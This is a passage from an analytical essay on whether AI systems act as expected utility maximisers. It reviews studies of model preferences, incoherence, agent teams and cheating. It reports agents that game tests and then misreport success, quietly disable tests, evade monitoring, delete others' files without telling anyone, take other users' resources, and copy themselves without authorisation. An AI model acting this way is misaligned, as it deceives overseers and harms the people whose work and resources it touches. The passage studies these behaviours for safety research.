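Here p gives a probability for each possible move, and v estimates the average final result from that position, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The program then looks further ahead along moves that have a high probability or have led to good positions. After each game, training adjusts v towards the actual result and p towards the moves that the search selected most often.

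AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a champion chess program, examined 70 million. In 100 games with a minute for each move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times, drew 72 and lost none. Timothy Lillicrap, one of AlphaZero's developers, had also co-written the paper with the figure of 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences.

AlphaZero has one fixed goal, the best expected result, which amounts to expected utility with three possible outcomes: win, draw or loss. It learned what was relevant by pursuing this goal, without human games to imitate or many competing values. So a single goal doesn't have to recreate the frame problem.

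Heylighen could reply that AlphaZero can judge what matters only in a very narrow domain. Silver and colleagues used the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but they trained a separate network for each, and a network trained for chess can't play Go well, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). This limits what the example shows. Language models are much broader, and they also show that one judgement of relevance can serve many aims. A model that can identify the most important parts of an alarm system can help someone install it or disable it.

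Heylighen implies as much when he says that developers must train models to refuse requests for bomb instructions and blackmail notes. This training would be unnecessary if good values were inseparable from a model's knowledge. The example of the robot with the teacup suggests a better version of his point. An intelligent agent needs some goals, because what is relevant depends on the task. But the robot's skill at finding what is relevant doesn't determine whether it makes tea, cleans the cupboard or poisons the tea.

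### Searching for a proof

Research mathematics is a harder test than chess, and Heylighen grants that AI has recently achieved impressive results in proving and disproving conjectures. By his way of counting, a proof of 2,000 words is one of 10⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. A machine that finds such a proof can't have examined more than a tiny fraction of them.

He answers that mathematics is a closed world. More computation helps a lot with well-structured problems such as theorems, code and chess, but much less with societies, markets or the weather, where information is incomplete and new things keep happening. He cites early evidence that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions.

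Mathematics does differ from politics in a way that matters here, because a proof checker can tell whether a proof is correct and no rival can change the rules halfway through. But this answer replaces the original argument, which relied on the number of possibilities. A closed world can have as many possibilities as an open one, and chess, one of his own examples, is closed. If the real trouble is surprises and poor feedback, plans become less reliable, but planning is still possible.

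Dangerous tasks also vary in how open they are. Predicting how a government will respond to a crisis is very open. Breaking into a computer is more like proving a theorem, because the attacker can quickly find out whether each attempt worked.

### Nobody removes every obstacle

An agent can do harm without foreseeing and preventing everything that might disrupt its plans. No agent could do that, and one that refused to act until it had would never act, so the argument about obstacles is correct to that extent. But a burglar who wants a painting plans for the lock, the alarm and the guard, not for everything that could go wrong. Suppose he expects five obstacles and has a 90% chance of getting past each, and there is also a one-in-three chance that something he never thought of will ruin the attempt. He will probably fail, but he still has about a 39% chance of getting the painting, which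 is a serious risk for the museum.

Heylighen mentions would-be Roman emperors, medieval kings and modern dictators who fought for power. None of them could compute the consequences of every step either. He explains their behaviour by an evolved instinct for dominance, which he thinks AI lacks. He may be right, but then the reason for reassurance is that AI lacks this instinct, which has little to do with the number of options.

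The weaker argument for instrumental convergence also still holds, because an agent doesn't need to rank every way of getting money to see that having more would help.

### What a model learns from human writing

Heylighen also expects language models to be decent by default. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will continue with something like "morally wrong and unjust", because people seldom write anything else. He thinks a model asked to maximise paperclip production might investigate new materials, but he puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero, though he jokes that it might get the idea from commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

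This is a good reason to doubt that a language model would take an instruction as literally as the paperclip machine does, but a weaker reason to expect restraint. People have also written crime novels, propaganda and detailed accounts of real frauds, and a good predictor of text has to be able to continue those too, because which next step is plausible depends on what came before it.

Developers also keep training a model after it has learned to predict text. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning as a kind of selection, in which successful responses become more common. If the people or programs that judge success don't detect how the model achieved it, training can strengthen behaviour that was rare in human writing. Suppose a model initially takes a dishonest shortcut once in a thousand attempts, and each round of training doubles the odds of its doing so. After ten rounds, it takes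 the shortcut about half the time.

He sees this sort of danger in forcing a model to maximise a single measure. He calls it a bad idea and warns that it would encourage the model to exploit loopholes. But developers could do it anyway, so the safety of such a model depends on how they train it. He adds that models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general, though he admits this guarantees nothing. This observation also concerns what models say about dilemmas, so measurements of how AI agents behave during real tasks are better evidence.

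### Without hunger and without hands

Heylighen's claim that language models have no drive to keep themselves going doesn't depend on counting options. An organism dies unless it repairs itself and finds food, and competition for food gave many animals an urge to dominate others, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. If the electricity failed, he says, a model would stop without doing anything to get the power back.

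In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) make the related argument that people use language as vulnerable, embodied participants in shared activities, and that language models lack all of this. They compare equating a model's output with human language to treating an Airbus as a guide to how hummingbirds fly. This is a good reason not to assume that a fluent machine has human motives. But it doesn't show how much the machine can do, since an Airbus can fly without working the way a hummingbird does.

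Heylighen is probably right that a machine selected for usefulness needn't want power for its own sake, as some people do. But it could still protect itself as a means to something else. AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game, but the program protects its queen because players who lose their queen for nothing usually lose. Heylighen would reply that a language model picks only intermediate steps that its training makes plausible. But making sure that nobody interrupts an important project is a very plausible step, and people often write about it.

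The other claim is that knowledge of the world has to come from interacting with it. Language models learned from what billions of people had found out over thousands of years. Heylighen thinks that models have now absorbed most of this, and that further progress requires instruments, experiments and people with experience and intuition. He therefore doubts that a machine could become godlike by rewriting its own program. This is a strong argument against a superintelligence that works everything out by thought alone, and it suggests that some dangerous projects would take longer and be easier to notice.

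But an AI system can interact with the world if someone connects it to laboratories, robots or human assistants. Some harm also requires no new knowledge. If one person in 10,000 falls for a swindler's message, he can send a million messages and expect about 100 victims without predicting who they will be. Heylighen's point that no system could predict which individual will commit which crime at which moment therefore doesn't rule out this kind of harm.

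### Agents that copy themselves

Heylighen does think AI could become dangerous in one case, if selection favoured agents that were good at growing and copying themselves, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Such agents might compete with people for electricity and spread like a parasite. He advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate.

Selection of this kind can work quickly. Suppose one agent in a million has a variation that lets it produce 10% more copies than the others each round, and its copies inherit the variation. After about 145 rounds, agents with the variation will be as common as all the others combined. This can happen without anyone planning it or any agent examining its options.

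The exception therefore makes the argument much less sweeping. A self-copying agent would face just as many possible continuations as a paperclip machine, and Heylighen still thinks it could be dangerous, so the impossibility of examining every option can't be what keeps us safe. He is left with a conditional claim about motives, that if people select systems only for usefulness, those systems won't develop their own drive for survival or dominance. That claim is plausible and valuable, but it doesn't cover harm done in pursuit of a user's goal.

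It is unclear how close the exception is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their earlier warning about AI that can evolve, which Heylighen also cites. They point to reports that AI systems have replicated without explicit prompting and have made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution hasn't yet produced this behaviour, but think the behaviour could allow evolution to begin. By their account, Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how near it is. For evolution to begin, the copies must also differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread.

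Müller and colleagues distinguish this open "ecosystem" from "breeding", in which people decide which systems to develop further. They think breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare disasters. A system that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks will fail about ten times in a million tasks, but there is a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will reveal no failures.

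Breeding may also be hard to distinguish from an ecosystem in practice. Companies run more copies of the models that users like, and Heylighen warns that a model can please people by flattering them, even encouraging their delusions. A model can therefore spread because it is popular, without copying itself or benefiting its users. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a measurable threshold for when a system is capable enough of evolving to need controls. They recommend looking at the whole system around a model as well as the model.

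## Do today's AI systems choose like expected utility maximisers?

Arguments about what AI systems must want are easier to judge alongside measurements of what the systems do. There are three separate questions: whether a model's stated choices are consistent with one another, whether they become more consistent as models become more capable, and whether a system needs consistent preferences to cause harm. A model might rank outcomes consistently when asked but lose track of what it is doing during a long task. A system with no settled preferences can still cause harm, for example by deleting somebody's files.

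### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preferences of language models fit a utility function. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They tested 23 models, 18 of them open-source.

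A model may answer the same question differently on another occasion, so Mazeika and colleagues recorded how often it chose each option and fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. If a parrot has an average utility of 2, a goldfish has an average of 1, and both utilities have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84% of the time. If the parrot's average is 3 instead, the model should pick it 98% of the time.

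Bales pointed out that any behaviour fits some utility function, but this test is harder to pass because the descriptions are fixed and the fitted utilities have to predict the model's answers to comparisons that were not used to fit them. For more capable models, these predictions were more accurate and circular preferences were rarer. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes. Random answers would be circular in a quarter of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular.

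More capable models also came closer to the expected utility formula. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The same pattern held when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of a future election. In that case the correlation between exam score and the difference was about −0.68, so exam score accounts for a little under half of the variation in the difference among models.

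Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities predict more than choices between "A" and "B" by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice among ten paintings. This is good evidence that the utilities capture something real about the models' answers, though a substantial minority of answers went to some other option.

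The researchers also predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity using a simple linear formula, which worked better for larger models. This suggests that the utilities are more than a convenient description of the models' answers. It doesn't show that the models use them to choose, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its decisions.

### When the way of asking changes the answer

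Mazeika and colleagues accept that a model's answers can depend on framing, so they present each pair of options in both orders and combine the results. This is reasonable if order is a nuisance, but it hides how often order determines the model's choice. Here is how often each of two invented models picks x over y.

| | x shown first | x shown second | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model P | 60% | 60% | 60% |
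| Model Q | 100% | 20% | 60% |

Models P and Q would get the same utilities, even though P mildly prefers x, with some noise, while Q mostly picks whichever option it sees first. Anyone who controls the order can therefore largely control Q's choice. Order can't explain the whole result, since a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between all options, and its preferences would be circular a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models answered more consistently across variations of the same comparison. But a model's answers can still be quite inconsistent even if averaging them yields few circular preferences.

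One of their own examples shows how much the form of a question can matter. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, yet they say the same model may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright. An agent with a single utility function would have the same exchange rate between those lives however it was asked.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the same model's test results varied a lot, including work by Federico Errica and colleagues on how sensitive models are to the way prompts are written. Hägele, Gema and colleagues also repeatedly asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, using the same wording each time, and it responded differently almost every time.

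More capable models aren't always closer to the consistent ideal either. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or another sum up to five years later. Larger models' choices fitted a hyperbolic curve more closely, on which a reward n months away is worth 1/(1 + kn) of its immediate value. If k is 0.1, a model prefers $1,000 now to $1,300 in five months, which is worth only $867 to it. But it prefers $1,300 in 25 months to $1,000 in 20 months, because these are worth $371 and $333. If it applies the same curve whenever someone asks, its preference will switch to the $1,000 as the dates approach, and a trader could charge it for each such switch.

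People also tend to discount the future in this way, and they are inconsistent when they do. Mazeika and colleagues rightly stress that the curve gives considerable weight to distant rewards, but it also means that the larger models were becoming more like people in this inconsistency.

### Wrong in the same way, or in a new way each time

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed in an essay that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory. He argued that acting only to maximise a utility function is an extremely strong constraint, and that it should be harder for more intelligent systems to satisfy because they are more complex.

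His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Anthropic describes the respondents as experts, and *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a critical reply, describes them as his friends.

It is unclear what the survey's respondents were ranking. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique of the later research, would probably agree that Google is less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is also far more capable now. Another commenter says the survey's questions mix at least two notions of coherence.

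Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, set out to measure coherence instead of asking for opinions about it. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The paper's measure of incoherence is the variance divided by the total error.

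| Four answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 10, 16, 10, 16 | 9 | 9 | 50% |

A model that gives the first set of answers is like an agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal, while one that gives the second set is like an agent that pursues the right goal badly.

Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

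The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy exam questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

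A rise in measured incoherence needn't mean that a model is pursuing its goal less reliably. For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests a model's code passed. If a model passes a test with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Its incoherence, which is its variance divided by its average error, is therefore p. A model that improves from passing 30% of the time to passing 70% becomes more "incoherent" by this measure, though most people would call it more reliable. This can't easily explain the result about longer tasks, because those are usually harder and a lower pass rate would reduce the measure.

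*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar complaint. A model with a tiny total error can get a high incoherence score if most of that error is random, which should not reassure anyone. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

Developers can also reduce random error without changing what a model aims at. If a model's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 3, its incoherence is 75%. Averaging six independent answers cuts the variance to 0.5 and the incoherence to 33%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect with o4-mini, but they note that an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

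### Two studies that seem to disagree

Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency grows with capability, while Hägele and colleagues found that it sometimes doesn't. Both could be right, because the first study measured brief choices, averaged over repetitions, and the second measured variation in much longer tasks. A model can rank outcomes clearly and still fail to follow that ranking throughout a long task. If it has a 2% chance of straying at each step, it has an 18% chance of straying at least once in 10 steps and a 98% chance in 200. Companies have since replaced the models used in both studies, so neither study shows how the newest models behave.

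Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They chose tasks with known right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives for those tasks were roughly right. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, the systematic part of the error could come to dominate as models improve. Rewarding the wrong thing is one of the main ways people expect AI systems to acquire bad goals.

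### Work without an answer key

Multiple-choice questions list the options, like the rows of the umbrella table, but most jobs don't. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that these tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and that they judge the results by the standards Epoch expects of human work. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

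A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, some newer and some older. None met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

How the models fell short matters more here than their scores. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. Stopping at the first attempt looks like Herbert Simon's satisficing with the aspiration level set too low. Missing the key findings is a failure to recognise what is relevant, and Heylighen and others consider recognising relevance the hard part of intelligence.

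These results count against predicting a model's behaviour by assuming that it will find the best available means to its end. For work like this, it is better to predict that the model will find a plausible one. The top score rose by 17 points in a month, so it is hard to say how long that will remain true. The results don't show that the models lack a utility function, because a perfect maximiser that knew little about graphic design would also do it poorly.

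### The same model, alone and in a team

If a model had a stable utility function, its willingness to trade one good for another shouldn't depend much on how the work is organised. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

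The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them and discharging everyone else would already cost $1,445 per patient. So the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the program into eight parts and handed each to a different coder. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. The table shows, in percentage points, how much smaller a share of sepsis cases the team's program caught than the single agent's.

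| Model | Team compared with one agent |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, this means about 16 or 17 more missed cases among the 28 patients.

A utility function inferred from these results could be misleading. Treating a patient costs $3,500 more than discharging her, so a program that treats everyone with at least a 5% chance of sepsis acts as if catching a case were worth $70,000, while one that waits for a 50% chance acts as if it were worth $7,000. Inferring utilities this way would imply that the same model values lives less when it works in a team.

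The transcripts suggest a more mundane explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they noticed it. Averaged over the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points. They call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Another model labelled the transcripts, and because the analysis is a regression, another cause could explain all three behaviours. But the teams' choices seem to have resulted largely from a lack of checking, which a utility function fitted to the outcomes would not have shown.

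The pattern was different on a second task, a program that recommends news articles. The team of Mythos Preview agents recommended only 3 points more misinformation than a single agent, while the gaps for the other models were between 12 and 17 points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference. So a more capable model isn't reliably more consistent across forms of organisation, and its behaviour on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

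Giving the agents a group chat or having them review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

### Sixteen agents and one budget

When the agents in a team serve different people, their goals also conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that acts for every user with a team in which each user has their own agent. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings where users share something scarce: researchers share an overnight computing budget, programmers need their changes approved before a deadline, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arrange a joint meal or trip. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the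 best possible outcome.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers' deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with each patient's details spread over several calls | 85% | 70% |

In the meal and trip scenarios, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

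Game theory predicts some losses of this kind, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but many of the teams' failures benefited nobody. As the groups sharing a budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The inactive agents never submitted their users' jobs, so they weren't acting selfishly on their users' behalf.

The meal planners often failed because they didn't read their messages in time. In at least 94% of cases, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking, but the message had reached that agent's working memory in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes but blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran the episodes without the block.

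Instructions also made a big difference in the clinic. Agents often offered urgent patients a waiting list or a later date when they could have moved a routine appointment. When Paliskara and colleagues told them to book a same-day visit, act on what they heard from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, which was better than the single agent had done without the instructions. A defender of expected utility theory could say that the instructions told the agents what their users wanted. But a few sentences changed the agents' behaviour more than one would expect if they had started with a firm aim and a good sense of how to reach it.

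One finding looks more like the pursuit of resources. When computing power was scarce, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per episode and Opus 5 never did, although all the models faced the same incentives. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher overall, so the agents may have been removing less important work, but they still took resources from other people.

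Copies of one model can fail to coordinate even when they have the same goal. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts had to send their jobs to service A or service B without seeing one another's choices. Suppose A can handle six jobs and B two, which fits the study's figures. If all nine agents choose A, only six jobs get done. Completing eight requires identical agents to make different choices. If each chose A with a probability of 0.81, they would complete 7.29 jobs on average. In some of the study's groups, however, every agent chose A. An agent that treated its own choice as evidence about its copies' choices, as in the theory of embedded equilibria, would have anticipated this problem.

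### How often agents cheat

Research on cheating provides some evidence about whether harmful conduct requires consistent preferences, because cheating is the harmful conduct that researchers have counted most carefully. The security company Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it fools the scoring system, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

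Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
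| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's capability index, yet both have among the lowest cheating rates in this table. If cheating came simply from being good at maximising a score, they should cheat most, so how developers train a model seems to matter more than how capable it is. Even the lowest rate, 0.8% per task, matters for an agent that works all day. Over 100 such tasks, the agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once, if each task is independent of the others.

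*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the tests included five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. The news site CyberScoop adds that cheating didn't depend on capability, and that models said it was wrong less than half the time when users challenged them about it.

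Agents have fewer chances to fool a scoring system in real work, but some still mislead people. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which programmers used AI agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent removed a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them, which is hard to reconcile with a single, settled ranking of outcomes.

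OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that their agents left test environments. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

So an agent can do harm without being anything like an expected utility maximiser. The agent that deleted another team's file needed only a task, access to the file and a bad way of doing the task. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings, which seems a better guide to the damage it could do than how coherent it is. Consistency matters more for harm that takes sustained effort, such as a long campaign to gain control of something well defended.

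### Shortcut or goal?

The same act of cheating can have very different causes. Training may have rewarded a model for passing automatic checks, so that it takes an easy way past a check whenever it finds one. This requires no plan, and the model may have no preference about what happens afterwards. Alternatively, the model may have a more lasting goal, such as a high score, and cheat because that is a good way to achieve it. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the worry that small-scale cheating is a warning about what a model will do when more is at stake. Cheating is much more likely to be such a warning if a lasting goal explains it, though a general habit of cutting corners could be dangerous too.

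Some of the best evidence for local causes of agents' choices comes from Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, a study of 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. When agents could see no work by teammates, 33% cheated in the first round. When they had seen a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The task's rewards don't explain differences this large, but a nearby example of cheating does.

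An agent that wants its work accepted should avoid a cheat that has just been rejected. When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even when the label was "rejected", which looks more like imitation than the pursuit of a score. In another experiment, 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. This result is harder to interpret, because almost as many (33%) cheated with no example at all.

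Other results suggest that something more lasting can develop. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem with no examples in view (70% versus 32%). According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. Either a broad habit or a goal could produce both results.

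A researcher could distinguish a habit from a goal by changing the situation so that the two lead to different behaviour. If the system then uses different means to pursue the same end, that indicates a goal.

| Change to the task | If the model has learned a shortcut | If the model wants a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The usual cheat still works but no longer raises the score | it keeps cheating | it stops |
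| The usual cheat is gone, but another is available several steps away | it mostly stops cheating | it looks for the other cheat |
| Cheating later requires giving up points now | it keeps the points | it gives them up if the later gain is larger |
| The wording changes but the rewards don't | it may cheat much more or less | it cheats about as often |

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) supplies some of what such an experiment needs. Its programming tasks contain deliberate loopholes that software can monitor, so nobody has to judge whether an agent cheated. The prompts also vary in how much they reveal about the loophole, so researchers can test whether a warning about one kind of cheating prevents others.

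In this experiment, the researcher should name the suspected goal in advance and use it to predict new cases, because one can always find a goal that fits past behaviour. She should also tell some copies of the model to get the highest score by any means, to check that it can find the distant cheat. Suppose 60% of those copies find it. A lasting goal is a good explanation if 55% of the copies without that instruction also find it, but if only 2% do, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

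A negative result would be less conclusive than a positive one. According to the critique of their work, Hägele and colleagues basically assumed away models that scheme to deceive people. The same problem would arise here, because a model with a lasting goal might recognise the experiment and avoid the distant cheat.
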